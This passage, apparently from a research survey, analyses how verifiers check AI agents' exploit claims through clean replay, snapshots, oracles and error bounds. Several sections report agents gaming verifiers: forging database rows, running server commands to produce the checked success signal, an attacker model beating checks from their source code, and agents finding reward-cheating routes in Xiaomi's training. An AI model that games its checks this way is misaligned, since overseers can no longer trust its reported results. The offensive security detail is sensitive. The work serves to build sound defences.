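| Hints about known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's source code and the list | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation was very effective against known exploits, most of which replace a program that the verifier runs. It made little difference when the attacker could read the checks and tailor its files to them. Even after the loop, an attacker with the source code succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the tasks.

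To see how much the list mattered, the researchers repeated the loop but kept the list unchanged. The attacker with the source code then succeeded in 86.6% of attempts instead of 63.1%. This is good evidence that choosing what to transfer is part of the defence, though the size of the effect may differ elsewhere because the researchers had selected tasks that the weaker model could both solve and hack.

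A list can also be too short. For a task that required a command-line image classifier, one repair cut the list to the expected output files. All 11 known solutions still passed, but a new legitimate solution failed because its launcher needed a second file that wasn't on the list. The system rejected the repair and added the missing file. Across all tasks, the loop lowered Opus 5's honest pass rate only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%.

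RECEIPT's submission interface can be seen as a very short output specification. Extending such a list to application data is harder because the origin of the data can matter. The archived invoice is supposed to be the owner's work, so whether the exploit is real depends on who created the invoice. These benchmarks mostly lack this difficulty because an output such as a repaired source file is supposed to be the agent's own work, and it matters little how the agent produced it.

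A newly found flaw has no reference solution either, so an evaluator could carry out ordinary actions in a clean copy and record which parts of the database change. If archiving an invoice changes only its status and archive date, the verifier could import only those two columns. This would exclude the forged permission and the forged owner. The agent could still have archived a draft invoice, which the application doesn't allow, so someone would have to check that a user can produce the imported values.

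### Could an attacker have put the data there?

*Spider-Scents* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a scanner for stored cross-site scripting, shows how much this check matters. In this kind of flaw, the application saves an attacker's script and later runs it in the browser of someone who views the page. A conventional scanner has to find both the form that accepts the script and the page that displays it. The *Spider-Scents* scanner skips the form and writes directly to the database.

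Spider-Scents fills empty tables with a few rows of invented data, then tests one text cell at a time. It writes a harmless script with a unique identifier into the cell, checks that the application still works, and visits the pages to see whether the script runs. It uses the identifier to trace the script back to its cell.

By the paper's measure, Spider-Scents could change between 79% and 100% of each application's database, while three conventional scanners averaged between 2% and 60%. Spider-Scents led to the discovery of 85 stored cross-site scripting vulnerabilities in 12 applications, and the other scanners together found 32.

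Writing to the database is exactly what makes the forged permission worthless as evidence. Olsson and colleagues therefore don't treat a script that runs as proof of a vulnerability. They call it an "unprotected output", meaning that the page would run a malicious script if one were in the database. They then establish by hand whether an attacker could have put it there:

1. Find the fields in the application that write to the same database column.
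2. Submit valid data and confirm that the column changes.
3. Submit the script and record whether the application refuses, alters or stores it.
4. If it stores the script, compare the permissions of the user who can submit it with those of the user who will see it.

The paper's results for the 133 unprotected outputs add up as follows.

| Result of the manual check | Outputs |
|---|---|
| No usable field writes to the column | 21 |
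| The application refuses the script or makes it harmless | 27 |
| The script can be stored, but permissions prevent a useful attack | 26 |
| A less privileged user can attack a more privileged one | 59 |

A verifier that accepted every script that ran would have been wrong about 74 of the 133 outputs (56%). An agent's claims might have a different error rate, because Spider-Scents tries every suitable cell, while an agent may choose cells it expects an attacker to reach. Still, the result strongly suggests that harmful behaviour in a given state is weak evidence that an attacker can create that state.

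Finding no way for an attacker to save a script is weaker evidence than finding one, because a plugin or another flaw may provide a way. WordPress, for example, displays two user-name fields without sanitizing them. The basic installation doesn't let users put a script in those fields, but a vulnerable version of a plugin for changing user names does. Of the 26 outputs that permissions protected, the paper marks 15 as exploitable in combination with a CSRF flaw and another 4 in combination with weak login checks.

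The count also depends on the threat model. Eight of the 59 exploitable cases are in CMS Made Simple, whose developers argue that cross-site scripting by a logged-in user is not a vulnerability.

The manual check took about 15 minutes per output, or roughly 33 hours for all 133. At that rate, a verifier's operator could reasonably check the few imported values on which an exploit depends. Checking only some of 100,000 imported invoices would be less safe, since the exploit might depend on a single forged row that was not checked.

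### Starting from the real state of a blockchain

Smart contracts provide accumulated state that the agent doesn't control. A blockchain records transactions publicly in numbered blocks, and a developer can create a "fork", a local copy that starts from the chain's state at a chosen block. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such forks in a benchmark of 541 real attacks.

For each exploit task, the agent receives the contract's address, a block number from the time of the attack, the type of flaw and the vulnerable function. It submits a test file containing the exploit. The verifier runs the file on a fork at that block and calculates the profit from the resulting transfers. The score is

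$$\min\left(\frac{\text{agent's profit}}{\text{historical attacker's profit}},\ 1\right).$$

On a set of 200 cases, the best combination of agent and model, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on average.

The fork includes the balances and trading reserves that existed at the time. In one case, the contract for the SafeMoon token let anyone destroy tokens belonging to someone else, and the original attacker made $8.6 million. On a blank chain, nobody would own any SafeMoon tokens, so an evaluator would have to invent the owners and their balances. Huang and colleagues criticise EVMbench for running its exploits on blank local chains.

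The fork serves as a baseline snapshot. Everything in it came from the chain's real operation before the agent began, so that state is known to be reachable and the verifier has to check only what the agent adds.

The agent can still forge state after the fork if its test file can use testing commands that real users don't have. The benchmark's own patch checker uses one such command to replace the code at a contract's address. A verifier has to keep such commands out of the exploit file, or accept only ordinary transactions from the attacker's account.

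A fork also preserves past state, but it does not reproduce the actions other participants would take next. Nearly all the cases in CyberChainBench happen in a single transaction, and the benchmark does not cover attacks that need a vote or a waiting period.

Anthropic uses the same method in SCONE-bench, which covers 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each container runs a local chain forked at a specified block. Both benchmarks draw on a public collection called DeFiHackLabs, so they probably share many cases.

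For a web application, the closest equivalent is a backup of a real installation from before the agent started. It would contain invoices that real owners had archived. The evaluator would have to remove personal data, replace the passwords and keys, and look for permissions granted by mistake.

### Saving state that the verifier built itself

If no such backup exists, the verifier can still avoid rebuilding the archive for every run. It can replay the permitted setup from the baseline once, through the web interface, in a clean copy that the agent has never had access to, and save the result. It can then restore that saved state for every run that needs the setup, so the invoice claim takes one five-and-a-half-hour build instead of three. None of these papers tests this approach.

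Snapshots can also speed up delta debugging. If the verifier saves one partway through a long history, every test that begins with the same steps can start from it. When a test leaves out one of those steps, the verifier must start from a snapshot taken before that step, because later snapshots include its effects.

The verifier can use an exploration snapshot as a guide here. Comparing it with the baseline would show that the archive has grown by 100,000 invoices, even if the agent left this out of its report. The verifier can then build its own archive without copying any of the agent's rows.

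If even one build through the interface would take too long, the evaluator can create a few invoices through it and write the rest to the database in the same form. The agent still has no influence over the data, but the state may be unrealistic. For example, if the application counts archived invoices as users click the button, rows written directly might never trigger the switch to the faster search, and a real exploit would fail. Direct writes can also break an application, so Spider-Scents checks the application's pages after every change and undoes changes that cause errors. The evaluator should disclose the direct writes in any verdict that relies on such an archive.

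## Which vulnerabilities do single-input test formats leave out?

The methods so far assume that the agent can submit the setup as part of a script, as a declaration or as a recorded history, but many benchmarks and training tasks accept only one input file. An agent that had found the archived-invoice flaw couldn't include the administrator's and owner's steps, so it couldn't submit a real exploit for replay. Scores on these benchmarks don't reflect such missed exploits, because the designers choose vulnerabilities that fit the format.

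### One file and a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and must submit a single raw input file that triggers the flaw. The oracle is a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to a program so that it crashes with a detailed report on errors such as reading past the end of a buffer. The verifier runs the file on the program before and after the patch, and accepts it if a sanitizer reports a crash before the patch and none after it.

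The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, which stores the input behind each crash. Wang and colleagues reran these inputs on both versions and kept only the vulnerabilities they could reproduce. This makes the tasks reliable but excludes any flaw that one file cannot trigger in a freshly started program. Wang and colleagues state that the benchmark covers memory-safety flaws, mainly in C and C++, and leave logic flaws and web applications to future work. The archived-invoice exploit would fail this oracle even if the agent could submit the whole setup, because reading another user's invoice doesn't crash anything.

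Single-input test formats are common because the infrastructure for them already exists. OSS-Fuzz tests a project through a harness, a small program that reads a file and passes its contents to part of the software. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) builds 77 challenges from published bug reports, each with a harness, a sanitizer and a known PoC. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a framework for running automated bug-finding systems, requires a project to have at least one harness.

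### Why training favours a simple oracle

The same format appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a series of AI models, describes training an agent to reproduce vulnerabilities. The agent receives a project's source code, the compiled harness and a description of one bug, and must construct an input that triggers the bug.

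The verifier's verdict is also the reward, so Xiaomi wants it to be accurate, deterministic and light on resources. A wrong verdict trains the model incorrectly, and one that changes between runs adds noise. Resource use matters because each training step covers 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each. Cybersecurity makes up 4% of the tasks, so each step includes about 1,000 vulnerability attempts.

Xiaomi rejects two existing oracles because their verdicts can be wrong or inconsistent. The first compares the program before and after the patch. If the patch is incomplete, this oracle can reject a correct PoC because the file still crashes the patched version. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the verdict. The second uses a language model as a judge, which can give different verdicts on the same PoC.

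CyberGym's results support the objection about incomplete patches. Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that crashed the patched version, and traced some of these crashes to 18 incomplete patches. They replaced those patched versions with later ones that fully fixed the flaw. Other crashes came from different bugs, including nine previously unknown vulnerabilities still present in the latest versions. The verifier correctly rejected those PoCs as reproductions of the described flaw, although they were still evidence of other flaws.

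Xiaomi instead takes the error type, such as a heap buffer overflow, and the crash location from the sanitizer's report on the original crash. The location is the topmost function on the call stack that belongs to the project. The verifier uses a simple text comparison and accepts a PoC only if its crash matches both the type and the location. The task description comes from the same report, so it includes the error type and function that the agent has to match.

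This rule can still give wrong results. Two different bugs can cause the same type of error in the same function, and one bug can corrupt memory that several functions later read. But the rule doesn't require the crash to come from a single file, and could be applied just as well to a crash that follows a long series of requests to a running server. The restriction to one file comes from the harness and the need for fast, repeatable runs.

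### What one file can express

A single file can contain a setup and a trigger if the harness performs several operations in one run. Wang and colleagues give an example in the ExploitGym benchmark from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A five-line script calls a function twice, tells the engine to optimise it and calls it again. The bug appears only on the third call, because the engine's optimisation depends on what it recorded during the first two.

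Network protocols can work the same way. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of agents that writes PoCs for harnesses. In one case, the agent had to carry out a three-phase handshake and encrypt part of it with a key it found in the source code. Another flaw depended on a historical date, which the agent could write into the input. Siroš and colleagues also found the same seven crashes in OpenThread when they packed a sequence of messages into one input.

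A single file could also reproduce the MySQL crash that built up over four test cases, provided the harness ran every statement in the file on the same live server. No file could reproduce the crash if the harness passed it only to MySQL's parser.

Whether one file is enough therefore depends on the precondition and on the harness.

| Precondition | Can one file supply it? |
|---|---|
| Internal process state | Yes, if all the steps happen in one run |
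| Sessions and tokens | Yes, if the harness handles the whole login or handshake |
| Time and concurrency | A date in the file can work, but waiting 90 days cannot; a script can start parallel operations if the target allows it |
| Stored data and its ownership | Only data that the same run creates, and usually without an owner |
| Accounts and other people's actions | The file can contain several people's messages, but the harness usually doesn't check who could have sent each one |
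| Configuration and connected services | Only options that the harness reads from the file |

Besides missing accounts, tests with several actors raise the question of which actors the attacker controls. If a file contains messages from both a server and its client, an attacker who controls only one side may be unable to cause the crash. The same doubt applies to the crashes that Siroš and colleagues found.

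A harness can also hide a flaw by always using the same configuration. In one library for converting text, *FuzzingBrain V2* found an overflow that the existing harness could never trigger, because the harness called a function that always allocates a large enough buffer. The flaw appears only when the calling program supplies its own small buffer. The system wrote a new harness that did so and confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes. An agent allowed to submit only an input file for the existing harness could not have demonstrated the overflow.

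*FuzzingBrain V2* also lists among its limitations flaws that need several inputs. For example, a malformed request may corrupt the program's state, and a normal request that follows then crashes it. The system assumes one input per vulnerability, so it cannot represent this sequence. It found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities in its main test. Of the three hardest it missed, one needed several simultaneous inputs, and another depended on a sequence of internal states that the system could not reconstruct from the code. These are too few cases to estimate how often the format matters, but they show that the limitation affects real test sets.

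An evaluator could in principle write a harness for the invoice application that reads a file as a list of actions, each assigned to the administrator, the owner or the attacker. The file would contain a declared setup followed by a trigger. The harness would need the same list of permitted actions and the same secret-based oracle as any other replay verifier.

### Restarting the target

Daniele (2024), in *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?*, explains why tools built for single inputs do badly on software that remembers earlier messages. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and the tools based on it restart the target after every message by default. The program therefore processes each message from its initial state, and the fuzzer never reaches states that require several messages.

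A harness for one function doesn't solve this. Suppose a bug needs messages $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ in that order. A fuzzer can test the function that handles $m_2$ in isolation, but it will miss any bug that comes from the relation between the three messages. If it does find a crash in that function, the analyst knows only one message and may not know how to reach the same point from outside the program, so the crash may prove that a vulnerability exists without proving that it is exploitable.

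Daniele describes several partial remedies. A fuzzer can send a fixed series of messages before each test, the tester can add a loop that keeps the program running between messages, or one input can contain several messages separated by a delimiter. With the last method, an ordinary fuzzer has little control over individual messages because it changes bytes without knowing where each message begins. A language model that has read the protocol's code can write each message deliberately, so this drawback probably matters less for agents. For all of these methods, the tester must still build a target that accepts more than one message per run.

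A test can also execute a vulnerable line of code without reaching the state in which that line fails. *SWE-Test* (2026) reports that an AI agent found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the media library FFmpeg, on a line that fuzzers had executed more than five million times without detecting the flaw. Daniele points out more generally that a fuzzer can cover most of a program's code and still visit few of its possible states.

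### A target that stays running

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues give the agent the source code, the compiled program, a launch script and a remote target that holds the secret flag for each of 898 tasks. The agent develops its exploit in a separate container that has no flag, then attacks the remote target over the network or in a virtual machine. It can interact with the target several times, using the results to decide what to do next. The target can therefore accumulate state, and the agent can ask a controller to reset it to a clean one.

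The three kinds of target differ in how much state they allow:

- The 520 ordinary programs run in containers as an unprivileged user.
- The 185 V8 tasks run JavaScript. The researchers removed functions that would have made reading the flag trivial, but kept timers and parallel workers because some real bugs need them.
- The 193 Linux kernel tasks run in a virtual machine that starts for each connection. Some involve race conditions, and the evaluator can switch on a setting that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users.

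This covers process state, some timing and some configuration. It also reduces the risk of contamination, because the agent can reach the target only through the access the task allows. For example, forging a database row in its own container wouldn't help the agent read a flag stored elsewhere.

The agent can reset the target during the attack, but neither the flag check nor the second agent's review, as Wang and colleagues describe them, reruns the finished exploit on a reset target. An exploit may therefore depend on what an earlier attempt left behind, which RECEIPT prevents by using fresh snapshots. If every earlier attempt used only the permitted access, the attack is still real, but the final exploit file may not work on its own.

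The review by a second agent is necessary because agents often use a different flaw from the one in the task. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used it for only 120. In an expert audit of 58 attempts, one model's judgements matched the experts' in every case and another's in 56. This suggests that a language model can judge accurately, at least on this question. The audit doesn't answer Xiaomi's objection, because it did not measure whether a judge gives the same verdict each time it sees the same PoC. An agent that reads a long record of every attempt would also be expensive during training.

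ExploitGym still has some of the limits of the single-file format. Most of its ordinary programs come from CyberGym, and the researchers kept flaws from other sources only if an input could trigger them through the chosen entry point. Success always means running code without permission, so an exploit that only reads another customer's invoice would not qualify. No task in these three groups needs an owner to act between two of the attacker's requests.

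### What a high score shows

A high score on CyberGym is good evidence that an agent can read a large C or C++ project and construct an input that causes a particular memory error. The score is of little use for judging whether the agent can find an exploit that needs several users, stored data or a changed setting, because almost none of the benchmark's tasks give it the chance to do so. By contrast, most of the web vulnerabilities that TAILOR attempted depended on existing state.

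*SWE-Test* argues more generally that benchmarks are biased when they measure recall against a fixed list of vulnerabilities, because nobody knows all the vulnerabilities in a codebase. Its own tasks avoid this source of bias by asking the agent for an input that reaches a chosen branch in the code. However, the agent must still answer with an input to one build of the program.

Training on single-file tasks may also fail to reward the search for state-dependent exploits, although this is an inference that none of these papers tests. If no single file can trigger a flaw, either the flaw never becomes a task or every attempt at it fails. Xiaomi discards any group of 16 attempts that all fail or all pass, because identical results provide no training signal. Such a flaw would therefore have no effect on training, however well the agent understood it.

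Skills learned from single-file tasks might still transfer to flaws that depend on state. Xiaomi regards vulnerability reproduction as a foundation for exploit development and other offensive work, and reading code or interpreting a debugger's output is useful for many kinds of flaw. Xiaomi also trained on coding, office and design tasks, so its overall results can't isolate the effect of the vulnerability tasks. Researchers could test transfer directly by training two copies of a model, one with only single-file vulnerability tasks and one with some multi-user tasks as well, and comparing them on new flaws that depend on state.

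Multi-user training tasks look feasible. Xiaomi already builds thousands of environments for its office tasks, with files, databases and imitation software. It restores each one to a fixed initial state and checks database values with ordinary code. An invoice application with three accounts could run the same way, and checking the attacker's session for a random secret is as deterministic as matching a function name.

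The harder part would be preventing rewards for cheating. When Xiaomi had an agent search its coding environments for ways to cheat, the agent found many that the researchers had not seen during training, and further rounds of repairs kept exposing more. An application with a database and several accounts gives an agent more ways to forge the result, so each of the 16 attempts would probably need its own replay in a clean copy of the application.

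## How many false claims does clean replay remove, and how many real exploits does it miss?

RECEIPT provides the most direct evidence on false claims. Lyu and colleagues added its defences one at a time and counted the false reports that got past each version. Nobody has measured as directly how many real exploits clean replay misses, so any estimate has to rely on experiments designed for other purposes.

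### False claims in RECEIPT's tests

In every test the agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of $20 and five hours per target. It had the source code and an instruction to look for cross-site scripting, but no hint about where. The 95 targets were open-source web applications in languages such as PHP, Python and Go. Fifty were the latest releases, and 45 were older versions with a flaw that had since become public.

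Lyu and colleagues ran the agent on 27 of the latest releases using five versions of the verifier, each with one more defence than the version before.

| Verifier | Reports | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| A script must run in a browser | 111 | 10 | 101 |
| Also: replay in a fresh copy | 67 | 13 | 54 |
| Also: limits on what the PoC may contain | 32 | 14 | 18 |
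| Also: separate attacker and victim roles | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Replay in a fresh copy cut the false reports from 101 to 54, a drop of 47%. The remaining 54 relied on self-injected signals or the wrong roles, which a reset can't prevent. The last two defences removed them.

The 47% is only a rough measure of what a fresh copy contributes. Some false reports probably broke several rules at once, for example by both writing to the database and acting as the administrator. Those reports are attributed to the fresh copy because Lyu and colleagues added it before the role checks.

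The first two rows also show that a verifier affects what the agent submits. When the agent judged its own work, it often saw its text in a page, concluded that it had succeeded and stopped. When the verifier required a script to run in a browser, the agent kept going and found five more real flaws, but it also ran many commands on the server to directly produce the signal the verifier checked for.

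Replaying a PoC in a fresh copy of the software doesn't expose a false claim if the PoC itself, rather than the claimed vulnerability, causes the failure. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran the scripts that Lotfi and colleagues' pipeline had written for 102 known vulnerabilities. Of the scripts that gave a success signal, Chen also ran 30 on a patched version of the software, and 20 still gave the signal. One of these was supposed to demonstrate a flaw that an attacker triggers by sending a malformed message during a connection that uses the encryption library OpenSSL. The script instead called an internal function with an empty argument, which crashes the patched version too. Replaying it in a fresh copy of the vulnerable version would therefore confirm the false claim every time.

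Chen's results also cast doubt on the 71 successes that Lotfi and colleagues reported. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different vulnerability from the one it was supposed to reproduce. Chen describes the study as exploratory, and the 30 scripts were not a random sample, so the two-thirds failure rate may not apply to other systems.

### What zero errors in 30 findings can establish

On the latest releases of all 50 applications, the full version of RECEIPT confirmed 30 findings. Lyu and colleagues checked all 30 by hand and judged them real. Twenty-four were previously unknown, and maintainers had acknowledged 12 of those when the paper appeared. When the same agent judged its own work on these applications, it reported 27 findings, of which 10 were real.

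A verifier with a small error rate could also produce 30 correct findings in a row. If a share $p$ of accepted findings were false, and each finding were independent of the others, the chance of seeing no false ones in 30 would be $(1-p)^{30}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

So the result rules out an error rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. RECEIPT also confirmed exploits in 22 of the 45 older versions, again with no false ones. Counting one finding for each of those 22 versions brings the total to 52 correct findings and lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 5.6%.

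These limits are somewhat optimistic because the findings are not independent. They all come from one agent and one type of flaw, and some share an application. The manual check also used the verifier's assignment of roles, so if that assignment were wrong for some application, both would probably accept the same false claim.

The limits also depend on how many false claims the agent submits. Suppose a verifier accepts all real exploits and 1% of false claims. If an agent submits 20 real exploits and 100 false claims, about one false claim will be accepted. If it submits 2,000 false claims with the same 20 exploits, about 20 will be accepted, and about half of the accepted findings will be wrong.

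Other benchmarks have found similarly few false acceptances. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether a chain of requests can induce coding agents to write vulnerable software. It took 100 cases that the oracle had marked as vulnerable, 20 from each of five common types of flaw, and reran each PoC by hand on a fresh installation. All 100 were exploitable, so the same calculation puts the upper limit on the false acceptance rate at about 3%.

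*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android applications. An agent explores the application and submits one exploit. The evaluator replays it from a prepared baseline, then runs hidden checks, called probes, that each test one security property. For example, one probe checks whether the phone's location recorded on a home-automation server has changed without the owner's app reporting it.

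At least one probe reported a violation in 124 of 500 runs. Zhang and colleagues replayed these exploits on versions with a particular flaw patched, and in 120 cases the patch removed the effect, which is good evidence that those exploits used a real flaw. The other four may still be real. One of them reached the same result through two separate flaws, so patching either flaw alone didn't stop it.

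### Why RECEIPT's rising count does not measure the loss

In the RECEIPT table, the number of real findings rises from 10 to 13 to 14 as the verifier becomes stricter, then stays at 14. A stricter verifier can't accept more real exploits from the same claims, so the claims must have changed. The counts therefore don't show whether the extra defences reject any real exploits.

They changed because each row comes from a new run, in which the agent reads the verifier's rejections and adjusts its plan. Suppose the verifier rejected three real exploits because the fresh copy lacked a precondition they needed, and the agent used the rest of its budget to find six others that needed no special state. The count would rise from 10 to 13, as in the table, but the table would not show the three lost exploits.

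How often clean replay misses real exploits also depends on the type of flaw. A PoC for cross-site scripting can often create its own starting conditions, unlike one for the archived invoice, so even a precise measurement on cross-site scripting would probably understate the miss rate for access-control flaws.

### What happened to the real exploits that RECEIPT did not confirm

The 45 older versions are more useful here because each is known to contain at least one flaw. To keep the agent from remembering the flaw or looking it up, Lyu and colleagues chose only flaws that became public after the model's training data ended in August 2025, deleted the code's later history and blocked internet access.

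RECEIPT recovered the known flaw in 16 of the 45 versions (36%). In another 6 it confirmed a different real flaw, and in the remaining 23 it confirmed nothing.

Lyu and colleagues attribute these 23 misses to the agent's exploration, but that explanation covers two situations. Sometimes the agent never found the vulnerable code, which affects only recall. Other times it found a possible flaw but couldn't write a PoC that RECEIPT would accept. Some of the rejected PoCs may have been real exploits that needed state the fresh copy lacked.

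The paper doesn't separate the two situations, so detection power could be almost anything. Suppose the verifier refused a real exploit in $u$ of the 23 versions. Counted by application version, detection power would be

$$\frac{22}{22+u},$$

which is 100% if $u$ is 0 and 49% if $u$ is 23. A researcher could narrow this range without running the agent again by taking the rejected PoCs from those 23 versions and trying to make each one work by hand.

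The agent that judged its own work made 10 real findings on the 50 latest releases, but only 4 could be replayed as written. Lyu and colleagues had to repair the other 6 by hand to make them run. In the smaller test on 27 applications, 2 of 5 real findings worked unchanged. A verifier that replayed these reports as written would have rejected most of the real findings.

RECEIPT itself probably loses fewer real exploits, because its agent has to submit a script in a fixed format and gets feedback when the script fails. When Sajadi and colleagues had agents write instructions specifically for reproducing an exploit, the instructions worked in 11 of 12 cases. It is also unclear how many of the six repairs involved a missing precondition, since a script can fail for simpler reasons, such as a syntax error.

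### Replay rates from other systems

*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* reports that replay reproduced 36 of 51 claimed effects (71%) for its system, TAILOR. That percentage is the share of real exploits that replay detects only if all 51 claims were real. Nobody has established that the other 15 were real, and if none were, replay missed no real exploits.

A replay from a clean baseline might reproduce fewer of the effects, because TAILOR's replays used state that its agents had already prepared. However, a failed replay doesn't always lead to a rejection, because TAILOR can accept a claim based on the saved evidence. Three more replays did not run because the PoCs contained unsafe shell commands. Blocking such scripts is reasonable, but it may also cause a verifier to miss real exploits.

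Figures for the whole system have the same gap. Of TAILOR's 88 failures, 20 reached the verifier and did not pass. If those 20 and the 112 accepted ones were all real reproductions, the verifier accepted 112 of 132 real reproductions, or 85%. The figure is higher if some of the 20 were false, but the paper doesn't report how many were.

The largest group of unexplained failures comes from MobileCybench. In 317 of its 500 runs, the evaluator replayed the agent's exploit and no probe detected a violation. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't show the application is secure. An exploit in this group may have been worthless, failed because a precondition was missing, or caused harm that the probes didn't cover.

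Some common replay mistakes should be rarer here because the instructions warned some of the agents about them. In the tests with a remote attacker, agents were told to log in again during the replay, look up identifiers afresh, test the script from a clean state, and not rely on anything they had created while exploring unless the baseline contained it. However, an agent whose real exploit needs state that it created while exploring and that the baseline lacks would have to abandon the exploit or submit a script that fails.

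### Three stages at which a real exploit can fail

A low detection power doesn't reveal what to fix. It helps to split it into three rates, one for each stage that a real exploit has to pass:

- **Expression.** The submission format has a way to state or create the precondition.
- **Reconstruction.** The replay actually produces that precondition in the fresh copy.
- **Triggering.** The trigger works and the oracle detects it.

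If $E$, $B$ and $T$ stand for success at these stages, then

$$\text{detection power} = P(E) \times P(B \mid E) \times P(T \mid E, B).$$

The second and third rates include only exploits that passed the earlier stages, so the rates can be multiplied even if exploits that are hard to express are also hard to rebuild.

Take an invented set of 100 real exploits. The format can express the preconditions of 90. The replay rebuilds the setup for 80% of those, which leaves 72. The trigger then works, and the oracle detects it, in 95% of the 72, which leaves about 68:

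$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.684.$$

The verifier misses almost a third of the real exploits, even though each stage looks fairly reliable by itself. Improving reconstruction would help more than improving the trigger and oracle. Perfect reconstruction would raise detection power to about 86%, while a perfect trigger and oracle would raise it only to 72%.

The archived invoice example can fail at any of the three stages. Under RECEIPT's rule, it fails at expression because the PoC cannot make the administrator turn on archiving. A verifier that accepts declared setups solves this problem, but reconstruction fails if the attacker's request arrives before the application has finished archiving the invoice. Triggering fails if the script uses the invoice number from the exploration session, because that number belongs to a different invoice in the fresh copy.

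A verifier's overall detection power can hide poor performance on one kind of exploit. Suppose 80 of the 100 exploits need no special state, and the verifier accepts 95% of them. The other 20 need state, and it accepts only 20% of those. It accepts 76 + 4 = 80 exploits, so its detection power is 80%, but it rejects 16 of the 20 that depend on state.

### What reference exploits reveal about the stages

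Zhang and colleagues ran the closest existing test of detection power. They had a working reference exploit for each of 24 vulnerabilities, 23 of which they found while building and running the benchmark. They replayed each exploit without an agent and checked whether any of the application's own probes reported a violation. The probes detected 19 of the 24, or 79%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 91%.

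In four of the five misses, the exploit had a real effect, but either no probe checked the place where it appeared or the baseline had no data to compare it with. More probes or more prepared data could fix these. In the fifth, the harm occurs only after a victim opens something the attacker has sent. The automated replay had no victim to open it, and adding probes would not fix this limit of the replay procedure.

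The 79% mostly measures the oracle. Zhang and colleagues used only reference exploits that had succeeded on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one, so an exploit whose preconditions they couldn't rebuild at all would never have entered the set of 24. The test is therefore weak evidence about expression and reconstruction, the two stages where accumulated state is most likely to cause problems.

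As with RECEIPT, the order of events in the replay could also cause it to miss real exploits, though these 24 exploits don't show this. In the remote-attacker tests, the evaluator runs the exploit before preparing the victim's app, so an exploit like the archived invoice could work only if the server's baseline already contained the result of the victim's actions.

*MOSAIC-Bench* has a similar selection problem. It argues that its oracle doesn't systematically miss exploits, since every case has at least one PoC that passes. This shows that the oracle can detect one way of exploiting each case, but not how often it would miss another. The cases that no PoC could pass are no longer in the benchmark.

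An oracle can also miss an exploit when the setup and the trigger both work. In Chen's example, a script used Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, to run the attacker's code on the target. The oracle reported a failure because it checked for a marker file that the code never created. In a trial of 20 cases, Chen found three in which the oracle missed a real signal and two in which it reported a false one.

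### Running an unreliable exploit more than once

Some exploits, such as those that depend on a race condition, have all their preconditions and still fail on most runs. Suppose an exploit works in 30% of runs, and each run starts from a fresh copy and is independent of the others. The chance that it works at least once in five runs is

$$1 - (1-0.3)^5 \approx 83\%.$$

A verifier that ran this PoC once would usually reject it, and one that ran it five times would usually accept it.

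Repetition also gives a false claim more chances to pass if ordinary events can trigger the oracle. Lyu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a verifier could recognise SQL injection by a delay in the server's response, but a busy server can cause a delay without any attack. If this happens by chance in 1% of runs, a false claim has a 4.9% chance of at least one apparent success in five runs. An oracle that requires a fresh random secret avoids this problem, because nobody will guess the secret in five runs.

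Requiring two successes reduces this risk, though the verifier then needs more runs to keep the real exploit.

| Rule for accepting a claim | Accepts a real exploit that works in 30% of runs | Accepts a false claim with a 1% chance signal |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one success | 30% | 1% |
| Five runs, at least one success | 83% | 4.9% |
| Five runs, at least two successes | 47% | 0.1% |
| Ten runs, at least two successes | 85% | 0.4% |

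Requiring two successes in ten runs removes more false claims and misses fewer real exploits than requiring one in five, but takes twice as long. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results. If the verifier keeps running a PoC until it succeeds, almost any claim will pass an oracle that can fire by chance.

Resubmitting also gives an agent repeated chances to pass. If a worthless PoC has a 1% chance of triggering the success signal by accident, an agent that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, even if the verifier runs each PoC only once.

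The evaluator needs to know how often the oracle fires by chance before choosing a rule. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replaying an exploit that does nothing, once for each of 25 combinations of application and attack setting. The oracle never fired, but 25 runs rule out only chance rates above about 11%. At that rate, five runs would produce at least one false signal 45% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a false signal. The test also doesn't cover an agent that deliberately produces the signal.

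Repeating a replay doesn't help if a precondition is missing. If archiving is off in the baseline, the invoice exploit fails on the fifth run for the same reason as on the first. An average success rate of 30% can therefore be misleading, because more runs may not confirm more exploits. If 30 out of 100 exploits always work on replay and the other 70 never do, five runs still confirm only 30.

MobileCybench gives each agent two attempts, but the results don't settle this question either. When an agent's first exploit succeeded, its second also succeeded in 20 of 22 cases with a remote attacker and 27 of 41 with a malicious app. But the agent wrote a new exploit each time, so these figures measure how consistently it can build an exploit, not how reliably a single exploit works.

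### An experiment that would measure the loss

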